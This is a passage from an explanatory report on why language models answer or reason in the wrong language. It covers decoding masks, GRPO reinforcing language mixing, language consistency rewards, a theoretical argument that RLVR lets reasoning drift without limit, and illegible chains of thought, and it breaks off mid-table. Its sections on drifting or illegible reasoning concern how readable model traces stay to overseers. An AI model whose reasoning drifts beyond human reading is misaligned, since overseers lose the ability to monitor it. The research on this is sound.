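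Translation quality hardly changed, but the gate blocks some legitimate foreign words. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters. It allowed English at 86.7% of the points where human annotators had judged Qwen3-8B's English natural. The gate also cannot distinguish Spanish from English, because both are in the Latin group.

Other remedies have different drawbacks. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* adds a fixed bonus to the score of every token in the target language. A variant adds the bonus only when the best target-language token and the best other token have similar probabilities, so the model can still use a foreign word when it is much more probable. The variant slowed generation from 1,146 to 838 tokens per second. Choo and colleagues retrain the model at confusion points. This raised the share of clean responses from 96.7% to 99.2%,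 with English allowed, and left average accuracy on other tests almost unchanged at about 58%. Ordinary fine-tuning produced about as many clean responses but reduced accuracy to 50.7%.

Masking acts after the network has computed its scores, so it can block a Chinese token whether that token ranked high because of a long vector, bad training data or a faulty chip. Any underlying fault remains and may still affect the words that appear. Zhang and colleagues did not know whether the commercial models they tested already had a filter of this kind. A low rate of confusion may therefore come from a model that rarely switches languages or from a good filter, which matters to anyone who wants to use switches as a warning sign.

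### What raises the expected rate

Models are least likely to answer in the wrong language when the prompt is in English. In the 2024 benchmark, at least 98.5% of every model's answers to English prompts passed the line-level language check, and detector errors could explain the rest. This was true even of the Llama models, which did badly in other languages. Rates for other languages vary even within one model. Choo and colleagues, who didn't count English words as errors, found no wrong-language text in 99.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's Chinese responses, compared with 93.5% of its Arabic responses.

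Naming the language in the prompt makes wrong-language answers much less common. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* found that Llama3-8B used the wrong language in 40.6% of French summaries and 99.6% of Korean ones when the prompt didn't name the language, and in 0.2% and 27.3% when it did. The instruction works better as a separate sentence. Command R passed about 85% of the time when "Reply in Korean" or its equivalent stood alone, and 69% when the request was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Complex tasks also cause more errors. GPT-4o's pass rate was 97.4% on simple English prompts asking for another language and 82.1% on complex ones, although Marchisio and colleagues found no clear effect of prompt length.

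Prompts that mix languages can cause even recent models to reply in the wrong language. *OLA* tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and three open models on sentences in Korean or English with a few words of the other language. Depending on the model, 60.9% to 85.8% of replies were in the language that human readers expected. For English sentences containing Chinese phrases, only 8.8% of GPT-5.1's replies were in the expected language. The models tended to reply in the language whose script filled more of the prompt, or in the language of its last word. When the prompt named the language, nearly all replies were in the expected one.

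Irrelevant foreign text can also make a model answer in the wrong language. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before English trivia questions, telling the model to ignore that sentence. Llama-3.1-8B still used Hindi script in 58.2% of its answers, even with greedy decoding, while four other models from 2023 and 2024 did so in 1.2% or fewer. A Chinese sentence never made Llama-3.1-8B answer in Chinese script.

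The answers in Hindi script were often correct. Of the 148 given to questions that the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, 120 were still right in meaning. *LinguaMap* (2026) also treats a correct answer in the wrong language as a different failure from an incorrect answer in the expected language.

Among the settings, a high temperature most clearly raises the rate of wrong-language answers, at least for models like Command R. Marchisio and colleagues also saw more language confusion when they compressed Command R+'s weights to 4 bits, which some operators do to save memory.

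By these measurements, a Chinese sentence in a leading model's answer to a plain English question is unusual enough to justify further checks, while a stray English word in a small model's Korean answer is not. For cases in between, the best baseline comes from running a few hundred comparable prompts on the same model version with the same settings. If none of 300 answers contains a switch, the true rate is probably below 1%.

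## Why reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces mix languages

The rates so far are for answers, and reasoning traces need a separate baseline because a model can keep its answers in one language and still mix languages in most of its traces. Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) causes much of this mixing, because it rewards a correct answer whatever language the reasoning is in.

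### The first public cases

Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 announcement of QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as an early report of language mixing. A better-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training it directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example responses. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces were hard to read, and some combined English and Chinese.

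Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English because V3-Base had learned mostly from text in those languages. That would explain which languages appeared, but not what part reinforcement learning played.

In January 2025, users noticed something similar in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. According to TechSpot, its reasoning would begin in English, move into Chinese, Persian or another language, and lead to an answer in English. This happened on tasks from simple counting to complex problems. One user pointed out that none of the five or more messages in the conversation contained any Chinese. OpenAI gave Gizmodo no immediate explanation, but outsiders offered several:

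- Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that AI companies buy expert-level reasoning examples from data-labelling firms, many of them in China.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, wondered whether OpenAI had used open datasets from Chinese developers.
- Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said that a model has no concept of separate languages, because everything it processes is just text.
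- Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, thought that o1 might have learned to associate certain topics with certain languages. Wang prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable.

Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said nobody outside OpenAI could confirm any of this because too little is public about how such models work.

R1-Zero is a partial test of Xiao's idea about Chinese labellers. It mixed languages even though its developers gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate, so mixing does not require such labellers. Chinese labellers may have contributed to o1's use of Chinese, but they would not explain its use of Persian.

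### Mixing at each stage of training

Li and colleagues compared models from different stages of training by giving them the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, in Chinese and in English. They prompted the models that had not undergone RLVR to reason at length, so that all the responses would be similar in length.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per Chinese problem | Tokens not in Chinese | English problems with a switch |
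|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
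| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, RLVR with a language consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

In the Qwen family, fine-tuning and human feedback reduced language mixing. But the first model trained with RLVR, QwQ-32B-Preview, mixed languages on nearly nine times as many Chinese problems as the instruct version. The later QwQ-32B mixed much less than the preview, so Li and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added some constraint on language.

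The direction of a switch matters. These reasoning models commonly use English words in their traces for Chinese problems, but Chinese words are rare in their traces for English problems, even in the model that mixes languages the most.

The DeepSeek models fit the pattern less well. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RLVR, so it should show the effect most clearly. But it mixed languages on only slightly more problems than DeepSeek-V3, and on fewer than half as many as R1, even though R1's training included a reward meant to discourage mixing. This contradicts DeepSeek's own account, in which R1-Zero was the model that had trouble with language mixing.

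Li and colleagues think greedy decoding may be responsible. They ran every model at temperature zero, which prevents any switch that depends on sampling an unlikely token. R1-Zero generated its training attempts at temperature 1, and Guo and colleagues tested their models at 0.6 because greedy decoding made long reasoning repetitive and the results unstable. But Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding for R1, so this explanation works only if it suppressed more switches in R1-Zero than in R1.

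The two accounts may also be compatible because R1-Zero produced fewer mixed traces than R1, but each was probably harder to read. R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in another language, about twice R1's 0.38%. In the responses that contained a switch, R1-Zero averaged about two switches and R1 about sixteen. R1-Zero seems to have left Chinese for one long passage and then returned, while R1 scattered short English phrases through its Chinese.

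Finished models differ in more than their use of RLVR, so comparing them cannot isolate RLVR's effect. Li and colleagues call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary for this reason. Following one model through training gives better evidence.

### How group-relative training reinforces mixing

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. For each question, the model generates a group of attempts (sixteen for R1-Zero), and a program scores them. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

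Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including every foreign word in it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and four of them mix languages. Three of the mixed attempts are correct, and so is one of the others. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1.

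| Attempts | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that mix languages | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Four that do not | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes mixing more likely, even though the reward does not take language into account. This can happen even if the foreign words did not help. If the mixed attempts also checked their arithmetic more often, the checking could have produced the correct answers, but the update would still reinforce the foreign words. If mixing had no connection with success, updates for and against it would cancel out over many problems, apart from chance. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect, so the pressure comes from problems that the model solves only some of the time.

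GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which could slow a change in its use of language. In R1-Zero's training, however, this penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to the way it wrote at the start.

Li and colleagues looked for this process in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They tested saved versions of the model on English problems from MATH500 and compared the scores of mixed-language and single-language responses.

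| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

In the first four rows, the mixed responses scored higher than the single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, although Li and colleagues write that mixed responses consistently did. This reversal means little because all the figures are consistent with a sample of 64 responses per step, which would leave only nine single-language responses at step 1,200.

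The amount of mixing is harder to accept. Two larger models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output never switched languages on English problems in Li and colleagues' main comparison, while this smaller model eventually switched every time. Small models may behave differently, but the figure could also come from a detector that misreads something in this model's output.

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides more convincing evidence by comparing different kinds of training from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Base. Before this training, the small pretrained model kept to German on 94.5% of German mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on German examples raised this to 99.1%, while GRPO on German problems, with no reward for language, reduced it to 0.0%. For Chinese, the rate was 91.4% before training, 98.9% after fine-tuning on Chinese examples and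 0.0% after GRPO on Chinese problems. GRPO on English problems hardly changed how often the model kept to German or Chinese.

One example is a German word problem about the profit of a mathematics club that sells cookies, cupcakes and brownies. The pretrained model reasons in German and gives the wrong answer, 131 dollars. After GRPO on German data, the model reasons in English, apart from the German word "Kekse" for cookies, and gives the correct answer, 78 dollars.

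GRPO probably favoured English here because the model was better at mathematics in English. Before training, it solved 49.1% of the problems in English and 16.3% in German. If a few attempts at a German problem switched to English, they would have succeeded more often than the rest, and GRPO would have made English more likely each time. On English problems, the model was already using its best language.

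### Which prompts produce the most mixing

Wang and colleagues measured how language mixing in reasoning models varies with the prompt. They used logic puzzles in six languages, in which the solver works out which of two to eight islanders always lie, and multiple-choice questions from 18 school, university and professional subjects. The traces mostly stayed in the prompt's language when it was English or Chinese, but often included English, Chinese or both when it was Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. One model's traces for Arabic prompts contained Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, though some of the Persian may be misidentified Arabic, since the two languages share a script.

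Two differences between the studies could explain the apparent conflict between this result and the 77.4% that Li and colleagues found for QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese problems. Wang and colleagues did not test that model, and they counted mixing differently. Li and colleagues counted a problem as mixed if its response contained even one switched word. Wang and colleagues gave each line one label, so an English term inside a Chinese line usually was not counted.

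Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview most often switched languages for a phrase that is shorter or more exact in the other language. In a Chinese trace, it described division by zero with the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. It also used English for technical names, such as "Pythagorean identity", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which it may have picked up from fine-tuning examples. It sometimes switched languages completely after getting stuck, mostly on harder problems.

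Harder problems generally produce more mixing. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and found an average entropy of 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. Harder problems also tend to have longer traces, and length may affect mixing separately.

Models mixed languages more on mathematics and science questions than on humanities questions, although their accuracy suggests that the questions were about equally hard. Part of this difference may come from the language detector, because detectors often mislabel lines full of symbols, which are more common in technical subjects.

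It is close to normal for these models to use some English when reasoning about a hard physics problem in Hindi, but unusual for them to use Chinese when reasoning about an easy history question in English.

A model can also pick up language mixing without going through RLVR itself. DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by distillation (training one model on another's output), using supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Wang and colleagues used the logic puzzles to compare three of these models with the ones DeepSeek had started from.

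| Original model | Average entropy before distillation | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The Llama model's entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.51 on Arabic prompts but stayed near zero on English ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would have drawn the reasoning on other prompts towards those two languages.

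### Scripts in the hidden layers

To look for the source of the mixing inside the models, Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, a tool similar to TunedLens, to find the top-ranked token at each layer. When the distilled Llama model read puzzles in Hindi, the top token was usually in Latin script until the last few layers, where it was usually in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Latin script was more common on harder puzzles, both in the hidden layers and in the written trace.

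For Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models, a script's share in the model's layers correlated with its share in the reasoning trace across difficulty levels, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.996. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the languages a model tends to use internally. But each correlation rests on at most seven difficulty levels, and difficulty may have raised both shares independently.

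Nie and colleagues' study of Llama3-8B showed that Latin script in the hidden layers is also normal when no switch occurs. The hidden layers therefore help explain why these models tend to switch into English, but are much less useful for predicting when.

### The language consistency reward

To stop R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had, Guo and colleagues added a language consistency reward:

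Language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words of the trace

Guo and colleagues added this number to the rest of the reward. To test its effect, they trained a distilled model with 7 billion parameters both with and without this added reward. Language consistency stayed stable with it but gradually declined during training without it, which is further evidence that the reinforcement learning itself produces mixing. The added reward left mathematics scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower. They accepted the drop in coding scores because people prefer readable traces.

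The language reward does little against short switches because it depends on the share of foreign words. One English word in a 200-word Chinese trace lowers it by only 0.005, while a correct answer earns a full point. In the example with eight attempts, if a tenth of the words in each mixed attempt are foreign, adding the language reward lowers the sum of the mixed attempts' advantages only from +2 to about +1.7. The sum reaches zero only when half the words are foreign, because the lost language reward then cancels the mixed attempts' 50-percentage-point higher success rate.

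This may be why R1 still switched languages on 27.1% of Chinese problems, though it wrote only 0.38% of its tokens in another language. Guo and colleagues also warn that R1 may reason and reply in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss in performance. They repeated their German training with an instruction to use the language of the question, and then with that instruction plus a consistency reward that made up half of the total reward.

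| GRPO on German problems | German problems answered in German | Average accuracy in six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| With the instruction | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| With the instruction and the consistency reward | 99.9% | 52.0% |

On the question about the mathematics club, the model trained with the consistency reward reasons in German and arrives at 76 dollars instead of 78.

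Accuracy seems to have fallen because a small model had to reason in a language in which it is weaker, not because the second reward competed with the first. In Chinese, the instruction alone raised consistency to 99.6%, and accuracy still fell from 61.3% to 53.7% without any consistency reward. DeepSeek's much smaller loss is compatible with this explanation if its test used mainly English and Chinese, the languages in which its models are strongest.

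How much mixing is normal therefore depends partly on whether the developer used such a reward and how much weight the reward had in training. Outsiders usually do not know this for commercial models.

### Whether drift is unavoidable

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller published a mathematical argument that RLVR allows a model's language to drift away from human language without limit. They prove three theorems about drift, measured as the model's distance from human language:

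- **RLVR sets no limit on drift.** Imagine a model that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Blending more and more of this model into the original never lowers the expected reward, and drift grows without bound.
- **Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit.** Training keeps the model at least as close to its example data as it was at the start, and the distance between those examples and human language is fixed.
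- **Limiting drift limits the reward.** For any cap on drift, there is a looser cap under which a model could earn a higher expected reward.

The theorem about RLVR shows that unlimited drift is possible, but it doesn't show that RLVR causes it. Sullivan and Koller make this distinction themselves and cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. The limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning may also be very high, so a particular supervised fine-tuned model can drift further than a particular one trained with RLVR.

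Under the theorem about limiting drift, a model can become more accurate while its reasoning stays readable. The drift measure covers answers as well as traces, so a change in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. Suppose a model writes exactly the traces that people would write, and that after any of these traces people give the right answer 90% of the time. If the model gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.37 nats. At 99.9999% the drift is 1.06 nats, and for a model that is never wrong it is infinite. In each case the traces are as readable as people's, and all the drift comes from the model making fewer mistakes than people do.

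Sullivan and Koller accept that the traces need not change, but argue that this still counts as language drift. They reason that if a trace leads people to a wrong answer but the model to the right one, its words must have taken on a different meaning for the model. This is plausible for problems where human reasoning usually fails, but less convincing where people reason well and occasionally slip at the end. The theorem also gives no estimate of how much a given limit would reduce reward. In DeepSeek's experiment, keeping traces consistent barely lowered performance in mathematics, which suggests that the reduction can be small.

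Sullivan and Koller propose that, in practice, drift accompanies new behaviour. If a model can already solve a task, RLVR only has to make its successful behaviour more frequent, but otherwise the model has to find a new way of solving the task, which may bring new ways of using words. They tested this by training three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning.

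Researchers measured readability by cutting each trace off at ten points and having three other small models guess its final answer without seeing the question. The traces from RLVR were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning for Llama and Gemma, but almost no different for Qwen. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, compared with 79% after RLVR. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, with Llama improving from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from about 3% to 12%.

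These results fit the proposal, but they come from only three models, which differ in other ways besides how new the task was to them. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of RLVR, because the fine-tuned models learned from clear, worked solutions, and their reasoning may have become easier to follow than it was before training.

The Llama and Gemma traces that Sullivan and Koller print are repetitive and awkward, but they are also all in English. Their examples from larger models are in English too, including a string of fragments from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by the testing organisation METR and a clipped phrase in the style of Anthropic's Claude, "Merge is owner-gated".

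Language mixing may need a different explanation from drift. Sullivan and Koller doubt that it is a form of drift, and results from two Qwen models give a reason to separate language mixing from drift. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed almost no drift after RLVR, apparently because it could already solve most of the problems. Yet the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B stopped using German entirely in Huang and colleagues' experiment. It could already reason in English, so training only had to make English more frequent, not produce a new way of writing.

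## Whether a switch means the reasoning is going wrong

Reinforcement learning can make language mixing common in a model that works as its developer intended, but a particular switch may still be a sign of a mistake. Some researchers think switching helps a model reason, and others treat it as an error. Experiments that prevent or force a switch are the most informative because they show whether the switch itself changes the answer.

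### Preventing switches

Li and colleagues masked all English words in the output of QwQ-32B-Preview, which had switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems in MATH500. The model could then write only Chinese and formulas, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%. A paired t-test, which compares the two runs problem by problem, gave p = 0.0017, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

The drop is 28 of the 500 problems. The mask should have changed only the roughly 387 original responses that contained a switch, because the model always chose its top-ranked token. On balance, about one in fourteen of those responses was right only because the model could use English.

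Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask itself may also do some harm by forcing the model away from the wording it would otherwise produce. But it doesn't always reduce accuracy. On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from China's college entrance examination, the model did better when it could write only Chinese.

Li and colleagues say this reversal occurs because the model's stronger language depends on the kind of problem. Without a mask, it solved 87.7% of the Gaokao problems in Chinese and 84.3% in English, probably because its training data contains such problems mostly in Chinese. On MATH500, it did slightly better in English, solving 92.6%. The explanation is plausible, but the Gaokao gap is only four problems.

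### Testing one switch at a time

Li and colleagues also tested individual switches. Where the model had switched, they made it continue in the same language. At some other points where both languages were likely, they forced a switch. They called a switch beneficial if the answer was right only with it, harmful if the answer was right only without it, and neutral otherwise. The Gaokao problems gave these totals:

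| Effect on the final answer | Number of switches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 382 | 14% |
| Neutral | 2,020 | 76% |
| Harmful | 268 | 10% |

Three-quarters of the switches made no difference to whether the answer was right. The other quarter may exaggerate the effect of language, because changing any word can alter the rest of a long piece of reasoning. A fairer test would also replace words with synonyms in the same language and count how often the answer changed.

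Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict which of the three labels a switch would get. While the model was writing, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced those it classed as beneficial. Over five random splits of the data, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 points on MATH500.

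These gains are too small to prove much. Each Gaokao test used about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a probe trained on Gaokao problems added one correct answer, and a probe trained on MATH500 added none.

Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing is a deliberate strategy, but their results support the weaker claim that some switches help this model and others hurt it. They also tend to attribute a purpose to individual switches. When the probe replaced the Chinese word for "elegant" with the English one, they explained that calling one's own solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. But they trained the probe only on whether answers were right or wrong, not on whether the wording sounded modest.

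### Reasoning in a stronger language

Wang and colleagues found much larger effects when they controlled the script of the whole reasoning trace. They gave three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models logic puzzles in six languages and masked every script except the chosen one during the reasoning. The models could then write their answers in any script.

For Hindi puzzles, restricting the reasoning to Latin script raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Latin or Chinese script also helped with Arabic and Japanese puzzles, and the puzzle's own script gave the lowest accuracy in all three languages. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the native script did about as well as no restriction, and forcing the other script clearly lowered accuracy.

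This is good evidence that a model can benefit from leaving a language it handles poorly. It is weaker evidence that mixing languages helps, because the models did no better when they could use both Latin and Chinese script than when they could use only one. Allowing the puzzle's own script as well made the results worse. The French result is also weak evidence about mixing, because the mask could not separate French from English, which uses the same script.

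A model can make the same move without a mask. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results at the two lowest levels.

| Language | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
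|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |

Although the problems became harder, the model solved more of them once it stopped reasoning in the requested language. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it switched to a language in which it was stronger. The switch may not explain the whole improvement, because the easier problems may have depended more on understanding Swahili or Telugu prose.

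The change did not always come with better results. When OLMo-3-7B-Think moved from the lowest level to the next in Chinese, the share of its answers in Chinese fell from 77.6% to 13.9%, and its accuracy fell too.

Some models leave the requested language from the start. When told to reason in Arabic, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking always used English instead, even on the easiest problems. It was the most accurate model that Shafique and Marchisio tested. A trace entirely in English is normal for that model and doesn't suggest that its reasoning is going wrong.

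### Switching when stuck

Most of the switches that Li and colleagues describe in QwQ-32B-Preview are short phrases, technical terms or stock expressions, and they look harmless. In one trace, the model is asked in Chinese for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). It reasons mostly in Chinese but uses the English terms "undefined" and "positive y-axis", and it reaches the correct answer, a distance of 3 and an angle of π/2.

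Complete changes of language are more worrying. In one example, the model writes in Chinese that the question may contain an error or that it may have misunderstood something, then continues in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4". Li and colleagues suggest that changing language might help the model start over or find new cues, but they report, without giving a failure rate, that the model often still fails to solve the problem.

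In these cases, the model has already failed to find a solution before it switches, so the switch may be a symptom of the difficulty without making it worse. It may even help occasionally.

### When a hard problem causes both

Harder problems produce more language mixing and more wrong answers, so the two can appear together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and switching has no effect on accuracy:

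| | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a switch | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Accuracy with a switch | 90% | 40% | 47% |
| Accuracy without a switch | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Traces with a switch are 28 points less accurate over the whole test than traces without one, but the two groups are equally accurate at each level of difficulty. Someone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that switching was harmful.

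Someone with access to the model can run a suspicious prompt twenty or more times with the usual sampling settings, then check whether the attempts that switch languages are wrong more often than the others. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of its difficulty, but it can't prove that switching causes errors, because an attempt that has already gone wrong may be more likely to switch.

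### Features of mixed traces

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, by Eleanor Lin and David Jurgens, makes this kind of comparison on a large scale. It estimates how several features of a trace relate to whether the answer is correct, controlling for question difficulty, model and language.

Lin and Jurgens analysed two collections of traces. The first has about 14,000 from 17 models, with prompts in 23 languages. They used half of it to develop their categories and the other half to look for links with correct answers. The second has 80,532 from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, which answered questions in Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba.

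They measured the balance between languages with the M-index:

M = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / ((N − 1) Σ pᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is the share of the text in language i, and N is the number of languages. The index is 0 for a text in one language and 1 for a text divided equally among the N languages. They measured the density of switching with the I-index, which is the number of switches divided by the number of places where one could occur.

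Wang and colleagues' counting problem has 43 English words, about 27 Chinese words and two switches. Its balance is about 0.90 because the mixture is fairly even, and its density is about 0.03 because the model rarely changes language. A 1,000-word trace with 100 foreign words scattered through it one at a time has a balance of only 0.22 but a higher density, 0.20.

Lin and Jurgens also had a language model rate each trace from 1 to 3 on how correctly it used the foreign terms and on how naturally it mixed languages. The table gives the main results from the larger collection. The last column applies each effect to a trace that would otherwise have a 50% chance of leading to a correct answer. For the four features that begin with "more", the effect is that of a one-standard-deviation increase.

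| Feature of the trace | Change in log-odds of a correct answer | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in English, not the question's language | +0.65 | 66% |
| Language changes between question and trace | +0.30 | 57% |
| More even balance of languages | +0.24 | 56% |
| More accurate use of foreign terms | +0.20 | 55% |
| Language changes between trace and answer | +0.11 | 53% |
| More natural mixing | −0.08 | 48% |
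| More frequent switching | −0.15 | 46% |

The effect is largest when the reasoning is mostly in English, which fits Wang and colleagues' experiment. Dense switching is associated with wrong answers, but the difference between 50% and 46% is too small to help much in judging a single trace.

The link between dense switching and answer accuracy is also inconsistent, with no significant connection in the broader collection. Burstiness, or how irregularly the switches are spaced, was associated with wrong answers in the broader collection and very slightly with right ones in the larger collection. Only the accurate use of foreign terms was associated with correct answers in both. Even that result has a weakness, because the model rating the terms saw the whole trace and may have given lower scores when the surrounding reasoning was muddled.

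Evidence from mixed-language prompts is also inconclusive. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found that mixing languages in the question lowered performance by about 11% on average, and that the reasoning then contained more unsupported claims and illogical leaps. But models did better on questions that mixed languages more densely. Mixing in the question may also have different effects from mixing in the reasoning trace, because a model has to interpret the question but generates the trace itself.

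Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned the three models on several tasks to test whether changing how a model mixes languages would change its accuracy. Training on translating sentences into English had the broadest effect. The models then reasoned in English more often and used foreign terms more accurately. Their accuracy across all seven languages changed by −0.07 points (95% confidence interval −1.03 to 0.79). Using a statistical analysis, Lin and Jurgens estimated that the new mixing behaviour raised accuracy by 0.46 points, but other effects of the training cancelled out this gain.

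The four languages with the least training data did better, gaining 2.26 points on average. Being able to switch into English may help a model in these languages, but the overall result suggests that the style of mixing has little effect on whether an answer is right.

### Traces that look broken

Some reasoning traces contain passages that make no sense in any language, unlike ordinary language mixing, which a bilingual reader can follow. Both raise the question of whether the strange text is useful to the model.

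Jose (2025) studied illegible reasoning in several models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Sullivan and Koller report that removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance. They take this to mean that text can look like nonsense to people and still be useful to the model.

Jose tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. The model answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded how illegible each trace was. Jose ran R1 through Targon, a company that rents out access to open models.

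The blogger nostalgebraist repeated this part of the study through another company, Novita, and published the results in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. A higher illegibility score means a trace is harder to read.

| | Jose's run, through Targon | Repeat, through Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
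| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The nonsense disappeared and the answers improved. In Jose's run, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces, or 70%, led to incorrect answers. These could have been the hardest questions, so nostalgebraist compared the two companies on the questions with the least legible traces. Targon's version of the model got 78% of them wrong and Novita's got 48% wrong, a gap that question difficulty cannot explain.

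Jose accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the results, and said the grader had also given some clear but difficult reasoning too high an illegibility score. Jose still thinks models get some use out of illegible text. In another test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, a trace's legibility had little overall connection to whether its answer was right. Clearer traces did better on some questions and worse on others.

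Both views can be right because removing the strange text tests whether the model does worse without it, while running the model properly tests whether it could do better with clear text. A model may depend on a poor piece of reasoning because it has nothing better to continue from. Removing text also leaves gaps in the trace, which could reduce accuracy even if the missing words had little value.

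nostalgebraist's result matters more to someone looking at a suspicious trace. Text that appears to help the model can still come from a faulty setup that makes its answers worse.

### Telling a harmless switch from a worrying one

The table lists features a reader can check. "Worrying" here means the answer is more likely to be wrong, not that someone has tampered with the model.

| Feature | What it suggests | Strength of the evidence |
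|---|---|---|
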